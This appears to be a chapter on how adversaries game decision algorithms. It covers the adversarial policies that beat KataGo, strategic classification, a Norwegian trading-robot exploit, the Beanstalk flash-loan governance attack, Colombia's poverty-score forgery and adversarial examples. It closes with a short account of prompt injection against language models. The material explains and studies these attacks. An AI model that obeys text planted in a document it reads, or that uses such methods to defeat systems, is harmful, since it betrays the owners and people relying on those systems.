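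If the website shows only whether a bid passes, the bidder has to find the pass mark along each criterion separately, by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie. With ten criteria that takes roughly 100 queries instead of 11, which is still few for a patient firm. With modern neural networks, an adversary can't just write down the equations and solve them, because the outputs don't depend on the network's internal numbers in a simple way.

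### Substitutes and copies

An adversary that can't solve for the model can collect inputs and the decisions they led to, then train a *substitute model* to predict those decisions. The adversary can test millions of inputs on the substitute unobserved and try only the most promising on the real system.

The substitute will be most accurate on the kinds of input it learned from. Even if it matches 99% of the real system's ordinary decisions, an adversary who looks for a strange input that produces a strange decision may well find one where the substitute is wrong and the real system behaves normally.

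An exact copy avoids this problem. Developers publish the internal numbers, or *weights*, of some models, and a spy or disgruntled employee could steal those of others. A cheaper option is to buy access, which a rival can often do if the government builds its algorithm on a commercial model. The rival can't read the weights this way, but it can enter any input and see the output. Experiments with the board game Go have shown that this can be enough for an attack.

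### How researchers beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Players capture a group of their opponent's stones by completely surrounding it, which removes it from the board. KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

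Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker started by playing at random and learned only from its own moves. Ordinary Go programs look ahead by assuming that the opponent chooses moves as they do, but the attacker ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little, so the researchers first used weaker versions from KataGo's published training history. When the attacker won often enough, they moved it up to a stronger version, and later they gave KataGo more search.

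The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker led KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was using. After Wang and colleagues restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained again, this time against the repaired KataGo, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo, this *cyclic attack* won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take KataGo over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker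 took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or some 53,000 hours on one Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017.

The attacker, which was trained on a copy of KataGo, loses to amateurs, but people can learn its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals practiced with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before the attacker did.

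KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such a ring. Within months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version using a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, for about half as long as the first time, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

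In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued practice on ring positions. For the second, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its judgement from small patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

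Each defence failed against a newly trained attacker.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's search (visits) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
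| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't take a stone back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training that attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row needed less than 5%, but it was much less effective when its opponent searched more, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The defences therefore made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computing. But they couldn't protect it against an attacker that kept learning, and a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks.

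KataGo has also lost to more ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start in each game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his early lead. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that in the second game he chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

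Shin relied on great skill, general knowledge of how strong programs play, and a two-stone head start. The researcher who used the cyclic attack gave the program a nine-stone head start and still won. They played different versions of KataGo under different conditions, so the handicaps aren't directly comparable, but the contrast gives some idea of how much it helps to know a specific way to beat the program.

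### Why a superhuman policy can still lose

A program is called "superhuman" when it wins nearly all of its games against people. Its win rate is an average over the positions that arise when both sides are trying to play well. Suppose a program makes 125 moves in a game and blunders in one position out of every million. It would blunder in about one ordinary game in 8,000, but an opponent who knows how to reach a position where it blunders could win every time.

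KataGo won't necessarily correct such a mistake by playing against itself, because it practises on positions that come up in those games. If neither copy ever tries to surround a large ring, misjudging rings doesn't lose it any games, so training doesn't correct the error. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and practice can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Some idealised forms of self-play do lead to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not reach one.

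The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. An owner who tests an algorithm only against strong, sensible opponents could therefore miss a weak, odd-looking opponent that defeats it. In the terms of the guarding game, KataGo has excellent average results but is highly exploitable.

SAGE's poker has only six cards, so a computer could work out a policy that loses at most about 0.01 chips a hand to an opponent who knows it. Nobody can do this for Go. Even for the small 9 × 9 board, a February 2026 update to KataGo's opening books fixed various blind spots and changed the verdict on some sequences from a draw to a win or a loss. Most government decisions have more possible inputs than Go has positions, but an algorithm that uses only a few of those inputs, such as the ten-incident rule, is much easier to check completely.

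The attacks on Go programs do not show that every governing algorithm can be beaten with little effort. An attacker in Go makes half of the moves and can steer the game for hours, whereas a firm that submits one tender has far less control over the algorithm's input. Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that Go programs are unusually vulnerable.

### Where a copy can mislead

The researchers ran KataGo on their own machines, but an adversary without a copy of the algorithm has to test the live system, which leaves evidence. The provider of a commercial model can log every question, and a border agency would probably notice if exactly 512 people crossed one week and 256 the next. A defender who spots the pattern can change the threshold, or keep it and prepare for the adversary's next move.

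Even an exact copy goes out of date. An attack that beat an early version of KataGo didn't work well against later ones. After KataGo's training changed in December 2022, the attackers needed further computing equivalent to more than a thousand days on a single chip. They could download the new version and practise on it, but a state that stole an algorithm last year may not learn that the owner has updated it until a plan based on the old version fails in a crisis.

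A rival using the same commercial model also lacks the private part of the system. Suppose State A gives a language model instructions on how to judge border reports, along with secret patrol logs and a list of known smugglers. State B can ask the same model about the same reports and get a different answer. It could try many plausible sets of instructions and look for an input that produces the answer it wants under most of them. This would improve its odds, but it couldn't be sure it had tried the real instructions.

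Experiments in Go give a rough idea of how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker's copy is wrong. Wang and colleagues took the attacker they had trained on KataGo and played it against two other superhuman programs without retraining it. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People did much better against other programs, because they understood the idea of the ring and could adapt it.

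A 3.5% success rate is of little use to a state that needs a particular alert to fail on a particular night. But a firm that can submit 50 bids, and loses little when one fails, has about an 83% chance of at least one success at that rate, provided the attempts are independent and nobody corrects the algorithm in between.

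## Steering the algorithm with real actions

An adversary who knows the policy can often get the decision it wants without falsifying any input. This counts as manipulation only because the adversary chooses its actions to produce that decision.

### Staying under the threshold

Nine incidents a week add up to 468 a year without ever triggering State A's alert. If State B would otherwise have carried out twelve incursions a week, or 624 a year, the rule has prevented a quarter of them and let the rest pass without a response. State B only has to count its own patrols and trust that nobody else will cause a tenth incident in the same week.

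State B can also make each incident bigger. If a crossing by three soldiers and a crossing by thirty both count as one incident, it can send ten times as many soldiers without changing the count.

Strategists call this "salami tactics": a state takes what it wants in steps too small to be worth a fight. Schelling discusses these tactics in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), and gives the example of a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and before long its parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. Similarly, a state might send a plane over a border and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, it sends more planes, and the flights become an established practice.

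Schelling thought these tactics worked because commitments are vague. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across the line, so every commitment has a threshold below which it doesn't operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. An adversary has to find it by trial and can misjudge it. Schelling suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold.

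With the ten-incident rule, State B can go straight to nine without any of that risk, but it can't creep any further. Salami tactics work best where no sharp line separates a minor trespass from a major one, because a government that has tolerated nine incidents then finds it awkward to object to ten. State A's software raises the alert at ten even after a hundred weeks of nine. This is an advantage over a weary official, but only for the incidents the software counts.

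Schelling also saw some value in being erratic. If a country sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to, its adversaries will be less tempted to exploit the loopholes in its commitments. A deterministic rule loses this benefit, because the ninth incident of the week is as safe for State B as the first.

### The strategic classification model

People adjust to thresholds too, and computer scientists have a standard model of how they do it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the model with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. Studies have found that children whose parents own many books do better at school, so the school might count the books. Parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody will read. The count is still accurate, but it no longer reveals much about the child.

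The model is a commitment game. The leader, called the Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The follower, called the Contestant, sees the rule and may change their input from *x* to *x*′ at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′), which both players know. The Jury wants to judge people by what they were before they changed anything, while the Contestant wants to be accepted as cheaply as possible. Write *g* for how much more acceptance is worth than rejection. A Contestant whom the rule would reject looks for the cheapest *x*′ that it would accept, and moves there if

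*c*(*x*, *x*′) < *g*.

State B makes the same comparison when it decides whether to stage four more incidents, but the Jury faces a whole population of Contestants who start from different places.

Suppose the pass mark is 10, passing is worth 3, and each extra point costs 1 but doesn't make the person more deserving.

| Original score | Cost of reaching 10 | Gain from passing, minus the cost | Final score |
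|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −1 | 6 (fails) |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 (fails) |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 (passes) |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 10 (passes) |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 (passes) |

Anyone who starts above 7 passes, because they either already score at least 10 or gain by raising their score to 10. Someone at exactly 7 would only break even, and Hardt and colleagues assume that people with nothing to gain stay where they are. If 100 people start at each whole score from 1 to 12, 300 deserve to pass but 500 do, so 40% of those who pass fall short of the standard.

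The owner could see from the records that something was wrong, because nobody would have a final score of 8 or 9 and 300 people would have exactly 10. But the owner couldn't tell which 100 of those 300 had started there. The owner could raise the pass mark in anticipation, though this would be somewhat worse for the people who deserved to pass all along.

An actor may have to give up something other than money when it changes its behavior to influence the algorithm. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spammer who could get a message past a filter by deleting its link to malicious software, but would then have no reason to send it. State B makes a similar sacrifice when it cancels incursions that it wanted to carry out.

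Each Contestant solves only their own problem, but the Jury has to foresee how everyone will respond. Hardt and colleagues proved that the Jury can do this efficiently when every possible input has its own price, however a person arrives at it. Books fit this condition because going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method stays practical as the number of possible inputs grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which studies the wider class of predictions that change what they predict, also treats finding the best possible rule as intractable.

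The model assumes that people know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. Someone unsure of the pass mark might buy too few points or decide the attempt isn't worth the risk, so the 40% figure is close to a worst case.

### How two traders moved a robot's prices

Two Norwegian day traders worked out how a broker's robot set its prices and used that knowledge to profit, and prosecutors took them to court. The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a firm specialising in automated trading. All day it offered both to buy and to sell certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange. Its selling price was slightly higher than its buying price, and Timber Hill aimed to earn the difference.

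The Supreme Court's judgment of 2 May 2012, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes the robot's flaw. The robot raised both prices whenever someone bought shares from it and lowered them whenever someone sold to it. Moving prices this way is sensible in principle, because a purchase is a sign of demand, but the robot did so however few shares had changed hands, even if most of its offer remained unsold.

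The traders discovered this independently and used the same method. They first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal price. They then made a series of much smaller purchases, each of which led the robot to raise its prices again. Once its buying price was high enough, they sold everything back to it.

An example with invented figures shows why this paid. Suppose the robot buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, trades up to 1,000 shares at a time, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then four lots of 10 shares at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The robot now buys at 104. The trader sells it 1,000 shares at that price and the remaining 40 at 103, making a profit of 2,980 kroner. The trader loses 20 kroner on the small lots, but buying them raises the robot's price enough for the trader to sell the large block for 3,000 kroner more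 than it cost.

If the robot had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares, the trader would have needed to buy another 4,000 shares to raise the buying price to 104. Selling all 5,000 back would have pushed the price down step by step, and the trader would have lost 5,000 kroner.

The traders also used the method in reverse. They sold a large block, lowered the price with small sales, and bought the shares back more cheaply.

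This worked only because few other people were trading the shares, which were in Hafslund, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell. In a busy market, other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the price between the traders' small purchases. Even with these shares, the traders had to hurry, often finishing the whole sequence within a few minutes, and they sometimes lost money.

The charges covered 42 instances for one trader and 30 for the other, between November 2007 and March 2008. Before brokerage fees, the first made 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance. Timber Hill's robot kept trading with the two traders for months. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging so much.

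### Why the judges disagreed

Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. It found that they had made the small trades only to provoke a reaction from the robot, according to a presentation published by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet (2010). An appeal court acquitted them the following year, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

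All five judges agreed that the wording of the ban covered the conduct. The trades were real and the traders risked their own money, but a real trade can still give the market a misleading signal or produce an artificial price. The judges disagreed about an unwritten principle of Norwegian law, under which courts don't punish conduct covered by a statute's wording if the legislature never meant to make it criminal.

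The majority decided, with some doubt, that the principle applied. Expert witnesses had testified that people in the market generally accepted such trading. The two men had acted openly and on a small scale, and because they usually bought less than the robot was offering, other investors had little reason to think the shares were worth more. Their trading had also helped to remove an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. The majority added that a firm might sensibly choose a cheap, imperfect robot and accept that others would sometimes profit from its predictable responses. The majority was reluctant to use criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a pattern that someone else had programmed.

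The dissenting judges saw no legitimate reason for the trades, because the men had created artificial prices purely to profit from them. They rejected the comparison with outwitting an unskilled human trader, because a person who kept losing money would soon change their behaviour, whereas the robot would carry on until someone responsible for it noticed. They thought the men should have reported the flaw to the regulator. They also doubted that only Timber Hill had suffered. A manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's financial products.

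The ruling didn't give traders a general licence to exploit robots. The prosecutor, Knudsen, asked in slides on the case whether people could now freely manipulate a market when the other party was a robot. He noted that courts would have to assess each case on its facts, that the majority had been in doubt, and that a new EU regulation was coming.

The dissenters' comparison with a human trader also applies outside share dealing. Each trade cost Timber Hill little, and its robot could not detect that the same pattern kept recurring. State A's counter has the same weakness, because the ten-incident rule treats each week separately. An officer who read the log would probably wonder about 52 consecutive weeks with exactly nine incidents.

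### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

On 17 April 2022, an attacker took far more from Beanstalk in a single transaction. Beanstalk is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. It issues a coin called Bean, whose price is meant to stay at one dollar. Users governed Beanstalk by voting on proposals, which could include instructions for moving its funds, and the software carried out whatever they approved. Users got votes as soon as they deposited certain coins.

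Normally the software carried out a proposal only after voting had closed. In an emergency it would act at once if the proposal was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

The attacker combined this emergency procedure with a *flash loan*, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no security. Almost anyone can therefore control a billion dollars for the length of one transaction, which was long enough to win an emergency vote.

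gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructed the sequence for the security firm Immunefi. On 16 April the attacker submitted two proposals. One would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and the other would donate $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine. The attacker then waited a day, still without the votes to pass either of them.

The attacker began the next day's transaction by borrowing $1 billion in three dollar-linked coins from the lending service Aave and about $44 million in other coins from two exchanges. The attacker then converted the money into coins that carried votes. Depositing these coins gave the attacker about 80% of the votes, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). The attacker then triggered the emergency procedure, which handed over the funds, and used part of them to repay the loans. Fortune (2022) reported that emptying the account took 13 seconds.

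Estimates put the total damage at around $182 million, but the attacker kept less than half of that. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, said that about $77 million in assets other than Beans was stolen, while a security firm cited by Fortune estimated that the attacker netted $80 million. Most of the rest was Beans. The team destroyed the Beans still in the attacker's contract, and the coin fell 86% below its one-dollar target, as The Paypers reported.

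The attacker needed Beans worth about 70 ether, Ethereum's currency, to qualify to make a proposal. Beyond that, the main cost was the loan fees. The plan would have failed under the normal procedure, because the votes had to be in place when voting closed and a flash loan must be repaid within a single transaction.

Beanstalk's software counted the votes correctly, and the attacker briefly held most of them. The voting rule relied on an unstated assumption that people with large deposits would vote to protect the project because they would suffer if it collapsed, which isn't true of someone who owns a deposit for only a few seconds.

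Security reviews may miss a weakness like this because the program works as intended. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) studied 28 attacks on organisations that govern themselves with software in this way. Most of the attackers' methods exploited the human and economic side of voting, while audits concentrated on errors in the code. The firm that audited Beanstalk's software later said that the attacker had exploited a different version from the one it had examined, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Beanstalk's developers disputed this.

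### Attackers who bought their votes

Beanstalk replaced its voting system with a group of trusted people who had to approve each action jointly, but other projects continued to give votes to anyone who bought their tokens. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes how a group used such a rule to attack Compound, a lending service, in July 2024. Over four months, 29 of the attackers' accounts bought large numbers of tokens. When the vote took place, the attackers held more than 680,000, about twice as many as other members suspected. They cast 82% of the votes in favour of their proposal in the last 34 minutes, which left their opponents little time to respond. Compound's members later gave someone the power to veto proposals.

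Buying votes is riskier than borrowing them for a few seconds, because the tokens may lose value while the attacker holds them, especially if the attack succeeds. Buying them makes sense when a project's funds are worth more than the votes needed to control them. Feichtinger and colleagues checked 26 projects and found that this was rare once they excluded the project's own tokens from the funds, since the price of those tokens would probably fall after an attack.

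One small project survived such an attack by making the kind of threat Schelling described. In November 2023 an attacker bought enough votes in Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment service, to take its remaining funds. Its members had too few votes to block the attacker's proposal. But a day earlier, fearing an attack, they had made their own proposal to lock the funds away forever. It would take effect first, and the attacker had bought the votes too late to use them on it. Neither side wanted the funds locked away. After negotiating through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The members could make this threat because the software would carry out their proposal as reliably as the attacker's.

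### The case that gaming is rare

Officials often cite the danger of gaming as a reason to keep algorithms secret. The US tax authority, for example, doesn't reveal the scores it uses to decide which returns to audit. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that such claims are usually exaggerated and that people can game an algorithm in only a narrow range of situations, even if they know a good deal about it.

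Cofone and Strandburg observe that most algorithms rely on *proxies*, which are measurable substitutes for what the decision-maker wants to know. An employer wants to know how well an applicant will do the job, but can only look at things like grades and past employment. They propose three tests for whether people can game a proxy in a harmful way.

- **How loosely is the proxy tied to what matters?** A software company that selects applicants by their magazine subscriptions is easy to fool. One that looks at their grades in programming courses is much harder to fool, because the easiest way to get good grades is usually to learn to program.
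- **How easily can people change it?** A short applicant can't grow taller for a job stacking shelves. A drug courier could avoid suspicion by paying for flights by card two weeks ahead, but that would leave records and might not suit the business. If an algorithm combines hundreds of facts about a person, they may have to change many of them at once.
- **Does the change lead to a wrong decision?** Someone who starts paying bills on time only to improve their credit score also becomes a safer borrower, so the lender is right to approve the loan.

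Gaming an algorithm is harmful only if the algorithm relies on a proxy that loosely tracks what it is meant to measure, an actor can feasibly change that proxy, and the change leads to a mistaken decision. The following comparison covers this section's examples and State B's plan to stage four incidents.

| Example | Is the proxy loose? | Is the change affordable? | Is the decision mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
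| State B stages four incidents | Yes, a count says little about the real danger | Yes, it costs 8 and gains 10 | Yes, State A goes on alert for no good reason |
| State B stays at nine a week | Depends why State A chose ten | Yes | Depends why State A chose ten |
| Pass mark of 10 | Yes, people can buy points | Yes, for anyone above 7 | Yes, for people who start below 10 |
| Timber Hill | Yes, a tiny purchase says little about demand | Yes, in thinly traded shares | Yes for Timber Hill, while the judges disagreed about harm to the market |
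| Beanstalk | Yes, a deposit need not last | Yes, fees and some Beans against more than $75 million | Yes |

Timber Hill and Beanstalk meet all three conditions, but people know about them because the gaming worked, so they are not evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. Cofone and Strandburg also offer little data for their own view. They mention that Canadian banks have published their criteria for assessing mortgages and that no gaming seems to have followed, which they attribute to criteria such as income and employment being hard to change. Otherwise they reason from examples, mostly involving individuals such as borrowers, job applicants and prisoners seeking parole.

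States and firms have more options than those individuals. A prisoner can't change the number of past arrests on file, but State B produces the incidents that State A counts. Timber Hill's robot and Beanstalk's voting system were exposed in a similar way, because each responded to one or two quantities that the adversary could supply directly. A government also has the resources to change many things at once, and it may value a single decision enough to do so.

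Complexity also looks like a weaker defense if the adversary has a copy of the algorithm. Cofone and Strandburg reason that people will struggle to understand a complicated formula well enough to exploit it. But another program found a way to beat KataGo by trial and error, even though KataGo's neural network is far too complicated for anyone to read. That program did have far more control over the input than a loan applicant has.

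They concede that an unmodified program will always return the same result for the same input, whereas a judge who notices that every defendant has started wearing a suit can stop giving weight to suits. They also warn that officials have reasons to exaggerate the threat, because secrecy can hide a biased or badly designed algorithm as well as protect a good one.

Whether a decision is mistaken can depend on what the owner wanted from the rule. If State A set the threshold at ten because it can tolerate nine incidents a week, State B complies by stopping at nine, as a driver does by staying just under the speed limit. But if State A chose ten because it expects a burst of border incidents before an invasion, a State B that plans to invade has a strong reason to hold the count at nine until it attacks.

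## Steering the algorithm with false or specially crafted inputs

State B's patrols, the Norwegian traders' purchases and the borrowed votes at Beanstalk were all real, but an adversary can often use fewer resources by tampering with the algorithm's inputs. If State B stages four border incidents, it uses up 8 to get an alert worth 10, for a net gain of 2. Suppose it instead files four false incident reports, which take almost no effort to write. State A has a 10% chance of spotting the forgery, in which case there is no alert and State B loses 30 through retaliation and embarrassment. On average, State B gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, three times what it gains by staging the incidents.

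A *forged fact* is a false statement, such as a report of an incident that never happened. An *altered scene* is a real object or event that the adversary has changed so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, even though the sensor records it accurately. An adversary can plant an *instruction in text*, hoping that a language model will follow a passage that the owner meant it only to read.

### Colombia's poverty score

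In the 1990s, Colombia's government used a formula to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked families about their schooling, housing, utilities and household members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the program, but each municipality chose when to hold its interviews and processed the answers itself.

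Local officials learned the formula from a presentation and a pamphlet that the government issued sometime after July 1997. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp break afterward appeared in the scores exactly at the eligibility line. From 1998 on, many more people scored just below the line than just above it, and the gap grew until the survey ended in 2003. The data, described in the 2010 version of the paper, cover about 18 million people in urban areas.

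Camacho and Conover checked whether the break had an innocent cause, such as Colombia's 1999 recession or a possible improvement in how municipalities found poor families. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain by appearing poor, and found no break at 47. A recession would make more people poor, but it wouldn't create a break at one particular score. The formula itself didn't cause the break either, since the scores from its roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers don't bunch below 47.

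When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores. The cheats had therefore mostly falsified the answers, which the program then scored correctly. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of those in the 1993 household survey.

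One municipality supposedly interviewed about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker, which suggests that someone in the local administration was responsible. Families may have cheated too, and some reportedly hid their belongings or borrowed children for the interview.

Local politicians had a motive, because a family that got health insurance might vote for the mayor's party. In the first few years, when many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, municipalities held unusually many interviews before elections. After officials learned the formula, lowering scores became the better way to win votes. The break at 47 was somewhat larger where the previous mayoral race had been close, but only in the six months before an election.

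Camacho and Conover estimate in a "back of the envelope" calculation that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of around 40 million. That equals a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The estimate relies on the household surveys for the number of people who were really poor. Some of the people who benefited may have needed the help, in which case the formula had misclassified them.

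The timing is strong evidence that knowing the formula helped officials cheat, but it isn't proof, because families were also learning during those years that they needed a low score, which increased the demand for cheating. Without the formula, an official could have guessed that answers making a family look poorer would lower its score, but not how many answers to change.

The score of 31 shows that forgery differs from the pass-mark example, where only people who started near the mark could manage to pass. An official who is already entering false answers can produce a 31 as easily as a 46. Because the program was deterministic, a set of answers that qualified one family would qualify any number of others.

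### Small changes that add up

A forger has to lie about something. An adversary who uses an *adversarial example* changes an input slightly, on purpose, so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. Let *x* be the original input, written as a list of numbers called *features*. In a photograph, these might be the brightness of each pixel. Let *δ* be the list of changes. An adversary who wants the decision *t* looks for a *δ* such that

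*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every feature *i*.

The limit *ε* (epsilon) is the most that any one feature may change. Researchers usually set it low enough that a person would not notice the change or would not care about it.

Many tiny changes can have a large effect if they all push the score the same way. Suppose a model looks for tanks in photographs with 1,000 features, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each feature by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a tank if the total is above zero. A photograph of a real tank scores 0.6. The adversary can change each feature by at most 0.1, so it lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Each change takes 0.001 off the score, and together they take off

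1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

The new score is −0.4, and the model reports no tank.

Now suppose each feature changes by the same amount but in a random direction. Most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

√1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03.

The photograph still scores close to 0.6. An owner who tested the model with random noise would conclude that it was very reliable, even though a deliberate change of the same size defeats it.

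The gap between aligned and random changes widens as the number of features grows. With *n* features and weights of equal size, aligned changes shift the score √*n* times as far as random ones typically do. That is about 32 times as far for 1,000 features and 1,000 times as far for a million, roughly the number of pixels in a small photograph.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks, though not linear, often behave almost linearly when the input changes only a little. Anyone with a copy of a network can calculate which way to nudge each pixel to make it misclassify an image. In the paper's best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After a change too faint to see, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

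An adversary without a copy of the algorithm can craft inputs using a substitute model, because adversarial examples made for one image model often fool another that does the same job, though less reliably than they fool the first.

### Road signs and battlefields

An adversary can set every pixel of a digital image, but it can usually change only the surface of a real object, and it doesn't control the light, the distance or the camera. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The target network misclassified it as a different sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car.

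In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Ningfei Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) took attacks from earlier research and tried them on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but overall they succeeded much less often than the earlier research suggested.

One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work in every frame. If it worked in 85% of frames, independently, it would get through 20 frames in a row only about 4% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, since a sticker that works at 30 metres will probably work at 29, but one clear view is still enough for the system to detect the sign.

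In the RAND Corporation's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attempts to hide objects from US military systems. They found many of these attacks impractical because the attacker would have to know too much about the model or change things it couldn't reach. The concealment methods that armies have long used against human commanders were often cheaper and more effective.

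Some of the simplest ways to deceive an algorithm need no mathematics. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, of a robot designed to detect people. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines who walked around it. Eight Marines then tried to approach and touch it without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

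The Marines didn't have the model's weights. They knew only that it had been trained on people walking, and they guessed correctly that it wouldn't recognise a person who moved in some other way. Strictly speaking, these weren't adversarial examples, because the changes were large and any sentry would have noticed a box crossing a field. But an adversary needs to keep its changes small only if a person is watching, so it can use obvious ones against a fully automated system.

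The robot that the Marines beat was experimental, and RAND's conclusion depends on attackers knowing little about the systems they face. An adversary with a stolen copy of a system would have a much better chance. In 2025 DARPA began a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks battlefield AI under realistic conditions, so the agency evidently considers the question open.

### Text that a model takes as an instruction

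A language model receives its owner's instructions and the document it is given to read as a single stream of text. Developers train models to follow the owner's instructions and treat the document only as material, but this learned behavior can fail. In *prompt injection*, an adversary exploits such failures by placing text in the document that is intended to make the model treat it as an instruction.

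This is still a choice of *x*, because the policy *f* also covers documents that contain orders, even if the owner never intended it to. But for that one document, the effect can be much the same as changing *f*.

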